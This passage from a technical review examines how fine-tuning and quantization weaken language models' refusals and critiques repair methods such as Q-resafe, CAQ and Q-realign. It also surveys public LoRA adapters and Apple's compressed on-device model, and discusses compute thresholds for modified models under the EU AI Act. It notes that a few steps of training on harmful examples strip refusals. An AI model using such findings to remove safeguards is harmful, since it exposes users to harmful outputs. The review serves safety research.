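| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 0% | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |

The Q-resafe paper describes the bottom row as Q-resafe without the step that identifies safety-critical weights, and concludes from the row's high ASR that this step is crucial. But that row has a share of zero, so no weights change and 42.2% is the unrepaired model's score. Leaving out identification would mean updating every weight, which gave the lowest ASR. To show that the selection matters, the paper would need to compare it with updating a random 60% of the weights.

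The usefulness scores also weaken the case for changing only selected weights. The selection was meant to preserve usefulness, but MT-Bench scores rose as more weights were changed. Even the 60% version beat the 16-bit original's 6.65, which is odd because it was trained to imitate the original. On AlpacaEval, the repaired model scored slightly below the original, at 69.7 compared with 71.4.

The training run probably used far fewer than UltraChat's 200,000 conversations. To complete one pass through all of them in the training time of 1.2 GPU hours, one graphics card would have to process 46 conversations per second, which is implausible for a 7-billion-parameter model.

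With ten harmful examples as training data, Q-resafe had an attack success rate of 13.5% on Llama and 10.4% on Gemma, compared with 85.3% and 61.3% for QLoRA. This comparison may be unfair to QLoRA because Q-resafe takes only the prompts from a dataset and generates new replies. QLoRA may therefore have learned from harmful answers while Q-resafe learned from the original model's refusals.

Q-resafe also reduced the ASR for other quantization formats, including the 4-bit formats NF4 (from 23.9% to 5.5%) and FP4 (from 35.2% to 6.0%). On benign data, models repaired with Q-resafe had an ASR of 5.9% at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits. Even a 2-bit model can therefore regain much of its measured refusal, though Chen and colleagues give no usefulness scores for the 3-bit and 2-bit models.

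The AWQ version skipped preference training. It kept the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and rounded only the others to four. Across six sampling settings, Llama's average ASR was 24.6% for the original model, 36.4% with ordinary AWQ and 25.0% with this version. However, if this version kept the default 60% of weights at 16 bits, it would use 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight on average, saving only 30% of the memory for weights, compared with 75% for a fully 4-bit model.

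### Contrastive alignment quantization

A developer can also try to prevent the damage while quantizing. Some post-training methods, such as OSTQuant, rotate and rescale a model's internal values to make them easier to round. These changes cancel out at full precision, so they affect the model's behaviour only through rounding errors. Contrastive alignment quantization (CAQ) learns the same kinds of change but chooses them to favour the behaviour of the safety-trained model.

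Let p, b and q be the next-token probabilities of the safety-trained model, its base model and the quantized model. CAQ minimises

KL(p‖q) − α KL(b‖q),

where KL(p‖q) is the sum of p log(p/q) over tokens, a measure of how far q departs from p. The KL(p‖q) term pulls the quantized model towards the safety-trained one, and the subtracted term pushes it away from the base model. The constant α sets the strength of the push.

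This objective can overshoot. Suppose the safety-trained model refuses a request with probability 0.95 and the base model with probability 0.40. With α = 0.75, the part of the loss that depends on the quantized model's refusal probability r is

−0.65 log r + 0.40 log(1 − r).

This is −1.16 at r = 0.95 and −1.84 at r = 0.99, and keeps falling as r approaches 1. The loss therefore rewards the quantized model for refusing more often than the safety-trained model it is supposed to match. CAQ's developers state that an exact match is optimal when α = 1, but the formula has no minimum at that point.

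The basic version became unstable in practice. On Llama 3.1, its perplexity rose from 10.7 at α = 0.75 to about 69,000 at α = 1. CAQ controls this by applying the pull only to the 500 tokens the safety-trained model considers most likely, and the push only to the 500 tokens on which that model and the base model differ most. With these filters, perplexity stayed near 8.4 at both settings.

CAQ's developers rounded both weights and activations to four bits and tested the models on SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions about safety.

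| Model | 16-bit, safety-trained | OSTQuant | CAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2, 7B | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the 95% interval for a difference is about ±1.3 points, so only the gain for Llama 3.1 is clear. Even that gain may be partly due to the choice of α, since the same model scored between 58.1% and 59.0% at the four other values the developers tried.

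SafetyBench is also a poor test of refusal. Kharinaev and colleagues found that a model with its refusals removed scored the same as the original on multiple-choice safety questions. AdvBench provides more direct evidence, and CAQ had a lower ASR on it than the other quantization methods tested, but that comparison covers only one model, Qwen2.

The effect on usefulness was small and uneven. Compared with OSTQuant, average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks rose by 0.2 points for Llama 3.1 and fell by 1.1 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. None of these tasks tested whether the models refused harmless requests, the expected side effect of a loss that rewards too much refusal.

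CAQ protects whatever behaviour its target model has. If a developer's fine-tuning has already weakened refusal, using the fine-tuned model as the target would preserve that weakness, while using the original chat model would pull the quantized model away from what it learned in fine-tuning.

### Restoring refusal while quantizing a fine-tuned model

In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) quantize a fine-tuned model in a way that restores its refusals. They first measure how well each layer's activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones. To do this, they divide the distance between the two groups' averages by the typical distance of a request from its own group's average. The original Llama 2 chat model separated the groups well in its middle and later layers. Fine-tuning reduced the separation, especially when the training data included harmful examples.

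The method uses the original chat model to define the separation between harmful and harmless requests. For each layer, Tan and colleagues used 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests to build a linear classifier, holding back a fifth for testing. The classifier's score is w·h + b, where h is the layer's activation vector averaged over a request's tokens, and a higher score means a more harmful request. Every layer's classifier was more than 90% accurate.

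They then quantize the fine-tuned model layer by layer, using 50 harmless and 150 harmful requests. For harmless requests, the loss penalises changes to the layer's output. For harmful ones, it is

λ log(1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where λ sets the weight of the safety term. A harmful request with a score of −1 has a loss of 1.31λ, while one with a score of 2 has a loss of only 0.13λ. Quantization therefore moves harmful requests towards the side of the boundary where the original model placed them.

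The program can adjust only the scaling of activations and the clipping range for weights. As in CAQ, scaling changes nothing until rounding, so the repair must come from rounding and clipping. Clipping can make large changes even at eight bits. If the program clips the example weights at 0.65, −0.91 becomes −0.65, a change of two steps on the earlier 4-bit grid.

In the main tests, Tan and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 on Alpaca with different shares of harmful examples. They compared Q-realign with Safe LoRA and three other defences:

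- Lisa, which balances the task and safety during fine-tuning
- PTST, which leaves out the safety prompt in training and restores it in use
- Panacea, which adds disturbances to the weights during training to help the model recover its safety.

Q-realign quantized the weights and activations to eight bits, while the other models stayed at full precision. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench and the average MMLU accuracy across five proportions of harmful data.

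| Method | No harmful data | 5% harmful | 20% harmful | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3.1% | 40.4% | 51.0% | 47.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 2.5% | 36.7% | 41.0% | 46.7% |
| Panacea | 2.1% | 12.9% | 41.4% | 47.5% |
| Lisa | 1.7% | 11.0% | 23.3% | 47.7% |
| PTST | 1.0% | 11.5% | 19.6% | 47.2% |
| Q-realign | 0.8% | 7.9% | 11.0% | 47.2% |

Q-realign was the safest method in every column and lost less than a point of accuracy. With clean training data, though, there was little harm to repair, and PTST did almost as well. The results are therefore more informative about accidental or deliberate contamination than about ordinary benign fine-tuning. With 10% harmful data, Q-realign also reduced the ASR from 67.1% to 4.0% for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and from 60.4% to 5.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, while MMLU accuracy fell by 2.3 and 1.5 points respectively.

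The repair was weaker at the precision QLoRA uses. Rounding only the weights to four bits gave Llama an ASR of 13.6%, compared with 8.7% at eight bits, and lowered MMLU from 47.8% to 45.4%. When Tan and colleagues rounded both weights and activations to four bits, the ASR fell to 2.9%, but MMLU fell to 28.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They attribute this low ASR to incoherent replies. The same thing happened when they used only harmful requests for calibration, which removed the penalty for changing harmless replies.

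### Requirements and costs

Q-realign is advertised as taking 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Q-realign took 1.4 hours on the A6000, the professional card used for the main experiments. Training the classifiers adds about ten minutes on an ordinary processor, but a developer can reuse them for other fine-tuned versions of the same chat model. Tan and colleagues claim that Q-realign requires the least computation of the defences they compared, but their table shows no extra GPU time for PTST.

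| | Q-resafe | CAQ | Q-realign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models needed besides the one to repair or quantize | 16-bit original, or another safe model | Base model | Original chat model |
| Data | Prompts | Ordinary calibration text | Harmful and harmless requests |
| Reported time for a 7B model | 1.2 GPU hours | 26 minutes on an A100 | 40 minutes on an RTX 4090 |
| Main precision tested | 4 and 8 bits | 4-bit weights and activations | 8-bit weights and activations |
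| Usefulness | MT-Bench up, AlpacaEval slightly down | Mixed, small changes | Usually down by 1 to 2 points or less |

The times are not directly comparable because the hardware differs and the times for CAQ and Q-realign include the quantization itself. OSTQuant takes about 22 minutes on the same hardware as CAQ, so CAQ's safety objective adds only about four minutes. Q-realign needs the least memory of the defences compared in its paper, 7.0 GB compared with 28.3 GB for LoRA fine-tuning, because it processes one layer at a time.

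The results above come from each method's own developers, and none of the three papers tests the other two methods. The safety scores cannot be used to rank the methods because the papers start from differently damaged models and use different tests.

### What the repairs reveal about the cause

Q-resafe lowered QLoRA's ASR from 42% to about 2%, but this does not show whether rounding or fine-tuning had raised it, because preference training can teach a model to refuse regardless of why it was complying. The AWQ version involves no training, so it is more informative. Keeping a large share of the weights unrounded returned the ASR to its original level, which suggests that rounding caused the increase in that test. This result does not show that those particular weights were critical, since a random selection of the same size might have worked too.

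CAQ and OSTQuant allow a cleaner comparison because they use the same kinds of transformation and differ mainly in the loss. On Llama 3.1, minimising the squared error gave an error of 0.437 and a SafetyBench score of 57.2%. CAQ had a larger error, 0.456, but scored 60.1%. This fits Kaya's finding that the direction of rounding errors matters as well as their size, although SafetyBench measures knowledge rather than refusal.

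Q-realign shows that a fine-tuned model can regain refusals without further training on the task or on safe replies. Tan and colleagues infer that fine-tuning weakens safety by blurring the separation between harmful and harmless requests. Their repair restored both the separation and the refusals, as this explanation predicts. But the repair pushed harmful requests towards the region where the original model refused them, which could restore refusal even if fine-tuning had weakened it in another way. A stronger test would increase the separation by the same amount in a direction unrelated to refusal. If the model still complied with harmful requests, separation alone could not explain the recovery.

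## Adapters and quantized models in public use

Researchers made most of the models in these experiments for a single study. Outside this research, people publish many adapters, and companies ship quantized models on phones. Public records show how common the two techniques are but contain very little about refusal.

### Counting adapters on Hugging Face

To choose their methods, Taraghi and colleagues retrieved the descriptions of 834,963 models on Hugging Face and kept those with a PEFT label and an adapter configuration file. They obtained 49,982 valid configuration files, about 6% of the number of models retrieved.

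| Method | Models | Share of the valid files |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 48,007 | 96.0% |
| Prompt tuning | 640 | 1.3% |
| Prefix tuning | 608 | 1.2% |
| P-tuning | 448 | 0.9% |
| IA3 | 100 | 0.2% |

Prefix tuning is a relative of prompt tuning that adds trained vectors at every layer. The learned prompts that lowered safety in tests by Taraghi and colleagues are rare in public use, but so is IA3, which had the most stable safety scores. The team tested LoRA at rank 4 with α = 16 because these were the most common values in the files.

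Many of these adapters were applied to models with no trained refusals to weaken. The five most common base families were Qwen (13,421 models), Llama (6,679), Gemma (5,661), Mistral (3,908) and GPT-2 (1,757). GPT-2 dates from 2019, before developers routinely trained models to refuse, and the counts for the other families combine chat models with base models. The most common named dataset, used for 432 models, was a collection of tweets for classification, and an adapter that only labels tweets may never receive a harmful request.

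The count by Taraghi and colleagues comes from a 2025 paper and is already out of date. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) puts the number of LoRA adapters on Hugging Face at "hundreds of thousands". Some of the increase may be due to how adapters were counted, since the newer figure refers to the site's own list of PEFT models, while the earlier count required a valid configuration file.

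For the newer study, researchers collected adapters for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model "or quantized variants thereof". This base model had the most public adapters at the time. The researchers excluded adapters with no licence information, an unsuitable file format, unusual LoRA features or damaged weights, which left 958. Some of these were for quantized bases, but the researchers don't report how many.

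Configuration files would not give a reliable count either. Fine-tuning programs often download 16-bit weights and round them to four bits while loading, and the adapter's configuration file then usually names the 16-bit model as its base, so a count based on that name would miss many QLoRA adapters. Counting adapter files also misses every model whose developer merged the adapter into the weights, including models quantized after the merge.

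### Mismatched and empty adapters

Many public adapters do not work with the model a user would expect. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) describes a check of 40 adapters for each of several base families, chosen at random from Hugging Face search results for the base's name and "lora". Between 0 and 15% of each sample passed. A 15% pass rate is six of 40 adapters, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 29%.

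The main cause of failure was that adapters didn't match the base model in the search: 66% of those that loaded had been trained for a different one. Many of these would work properly on their own base, so the figure measures how often a careless user would choose a mismatched adapter, not how many adapters are defective. Another 18% had weights so close to zero that they changed almost nothing. An adapter uploaded before training would look like this, since LoRA starts with the matrix B at zero.

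Adapters that do nothing would distort a survey of safety. If working adapters raise the attack success rate by 10 points on average and 18% of the sample do nothing, the measured average rise would be 8.2 points. Loading adapters on the wrong base model could inflate the measured rise, because a judge may label incoherent replies as harmful.

### Apple's on-device model

Apple's language model for phones and other devices combines heavy quantization with several kinds of adapter. Apple (2025) describes a model with about 3 billion parameters that uses 2 bits per weight, with 4 bits for the embeddings and 8 for the key-value cache. At 2 bits each, 3 billion weights occupy 0.75 GB, compared with 6 GB at 16 bits.

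*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) disputes reports of a uniform 2-bit scheme and describes a different kind of low-bit compression. Apple's own account, which gives the bit-width and the formula, is the better source.

Apple used quantization-aware training, with four evenly spaced levels at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 times the step size. Training also adjusts a factor f that scales the range the levels cover. If the outermost levels lie at f times the largest absolute weight, the five example weights from the opening section round as follows.

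| Original weight | Restored, f = 1 | Restored, f = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| −0.35 | −0.30 | −0.24 |
| 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| −0.91 | −0.91 | −0.73 |
| 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Shrinking the range clips the largest weight but lowers the total squared error from 0.137 to 0.083. Individual errors are still large, and the weight 0.08 triples.

Adapters have three roles in Apple's system. After compressing the model, Apple freezes its weights and trains LoRA adapters to recover the lost quality. It uses the same data recipe as for the base model, so the training data is much broader than in most QLoRA safety tests. Apple trains other adapters to specialise the model for its own features, and includes safety data in their training. Outside developers can also train rank-32 adapters for their apps. Each of these works with only one version of the base model, so a developer must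 train a new one after every update, and a safety test of the old adapter would not cover the new one.

Apple reports the combined effect of compression and recovery adapters on MMLU and on IFEval, a test of whether models follow precise instructions.

| Version | Bits per weight | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-device, original | 16 | 67.8 | 85.1 |
| On-device, compressed | 2 | 64.4 | 82.3 |
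| Server, original | 16 | 80.0 | 89.1 |
| Server, compressed | 3.6 | 79.2 | 90.2 |

There is no such comparison for safety. Apple writes that it assessed the models and every feature before deployment, using human reviewers and automated grading, but it gives no scores and does not say whether those tests used the 16-bit or the compressed model. It does mark which results came from the compressed version in its human comparisons of general quality.

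Protection can also come from outside the model's weights. Separate guardrail models screen for harmful prompts, and Apple's developer framework applies safety checks to the model's inputs and outputs in third-party apps. These filters might still stop a harmful request if compression or an adapter weakened the model's refusals. Most experiments in earlier sections tested models without such filters, so their attack success rates do not carry over directly to a finished product.

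Meta, like Apple, has combined adapters with quantization. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Meta released quantized versions of its Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters for use on phones. It made one set with quantization-aware training and LoRA adapters, and another with a post-training method.

### Who must retest a modified model

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Somebody who fine-tunes such a model and releases the result could in principle become the provider of a new model. The European Commission (2025) limits this in its guidelines on the act to modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

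The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. If the modifier cannot find or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk. The Commission reasons that this much extra training would probably change a model significantly. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and expects the number to grow.

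A modifier who crossed the threshold would not necessarily have to run a new safety test. For most models, the modifier would have to document the changes and new training data, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data. The duty to carry out adversarial testing, which includes trying to provoke harmful replies, applies to models with systemic risk. The small models that people usually fine-tune on one graphics card fall well outside that group.

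The law firm CMS, in *General-purpose AI models*, describes a company that builds a fine-tuned model into a chatbot as the provider of an AI system, which is the finished product rather than the model inside it. Separate rules apply to systems, and they are strictest for high-risk uses. The model rules don't require anyone to repeat the refusal tests for an ordinary chatbot with a lightly fine-tuned model, so whoever releases the model decides whether to repeat them.

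The European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave the same threshold in April 2026. According to the FAQ, those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The FAQ adds that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The Commission gained the power to enforce the model rules, including with fines, on 2 August 2026. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, officials plan to start with technical discussions with companies and use formal powers when the discussions fail.

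### The compute of a typical adapter run

A standard estimate of training compute is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. Apple trained its on-device model on about 14 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 3 × 10⁹ × 14 × 10¹² = 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

LoRA needs about 4ND operations, two thirds as many as full fine-tuning. Taraghi and colleagues trained on about 20,800 examples for one or five epochs, and five epochs come to 104 million tokens if each example averages 1,000 tokens. Post-training quantization needs only forward passes over a small calibration set, at 2ND. The table assumes 128 calibration texts of 2,048 tokens each and a model the size of Apple's.

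| Step | Tokens | FLOP | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 14 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ | 100% |
| The Commission's line | – | 8.4 × 10²² | 33% |
| LoRA, five epochs | 104 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0005% |
| LoRA, one epoch | 21 million | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 0.0001% |
| Calibration for quantization | 262,144 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0000006% |

The longer LoRA run uses about 67,000 times less compute than the threshold. To reach it, the developer would have to train the adapter on 7 trillion tokens, half as many as Apple used in pretraining. If the examples were ten times as long, the run would still fall short by a factor of several thousand. Recomputing activations to save memory, as many QLoRA users do, would increase the compute by only about half.

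The result is similar when the original model's training compute is unknown and the fallback threshold of a third of 10²³ FLOP applies. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the same five epochs would take 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, one ten-thousandth of that threshold.

Compute is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning affects refusal. In one experiment described earlier, six training steps on harmful examples removed most of Llama 2's refusals. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), written by compliance professionals, argues more generally that the compute threshold may miss changes that need little computation but substantially alter a model's risks. It advises businesses to assess the risks of any modification.

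The Commission can reply that the threshold is only indicative and that the underlying test is a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But a small model that stops refusing harmful requests may not meet that test either. It has gained no new ability, since the knowledge was already in its weights, and it was never in the class of models with systemic risk. A regulator could argue that removing the refusals in effect increases the model's capabilities, but the guidelines do not settle whether this counts.

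There is also a case for keeping the threshold high. According to the FAQ, this is meant to let developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. A rule that covered every adapter would apply to hundreds of thousands of uploads, including tweet classifiers and empty files. A rule based on measured loss of refusal would target the problem more directly, but anyone who modified a model would have to run the test to find out whether the rule applied.

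### The missing field measurements

None of the studies of public adapters cited here measured refusal in models that people had both fine-tuned and quantized. Taraghi and colleagues counted public adapters but ran their safety tests on models they had trained themselves. *Audit Before You Merge* checked whether adapters matched their bases, and *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* examined whether people could usefully combine them. The counts therefore don't show how many public models have lost their refusals, though other researchers may have measured refusal in such models.

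The number of uploads is also a poor measure of exposure. One popular adapter may be used for more requests than thousands that nobody downloads, and companies keep many adapters private. Download figures would not show which users run the model behind a filter, which system prompt they use, or whether they quantize the weights again on their own computers.

It would be feasible to test how often public adapters remove refusals. Researchers could sample 200 adapters for chat models, with the chance of selection proportional to downloads. They would load each adapter on the base model it was trained for and exclude any that change nothing. If 10% of the adapted models had lost most of their refusals, the 95% interval would be about 6 to 14%. Testing each base model without its adapter, at the same precision, would show how much the adapter had changed the model's refusals.

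Such a survey could measure how common the problem is but could not fully explain its cause. To separate the effect of a 4-bit base from the effect of the training, researchers would have to train a second adapter at 16 bits on the original data. They would often struggle to identify that data, since the five most common datasets appear in only about 2% of the adapters that Taraghi and colleagues counted.
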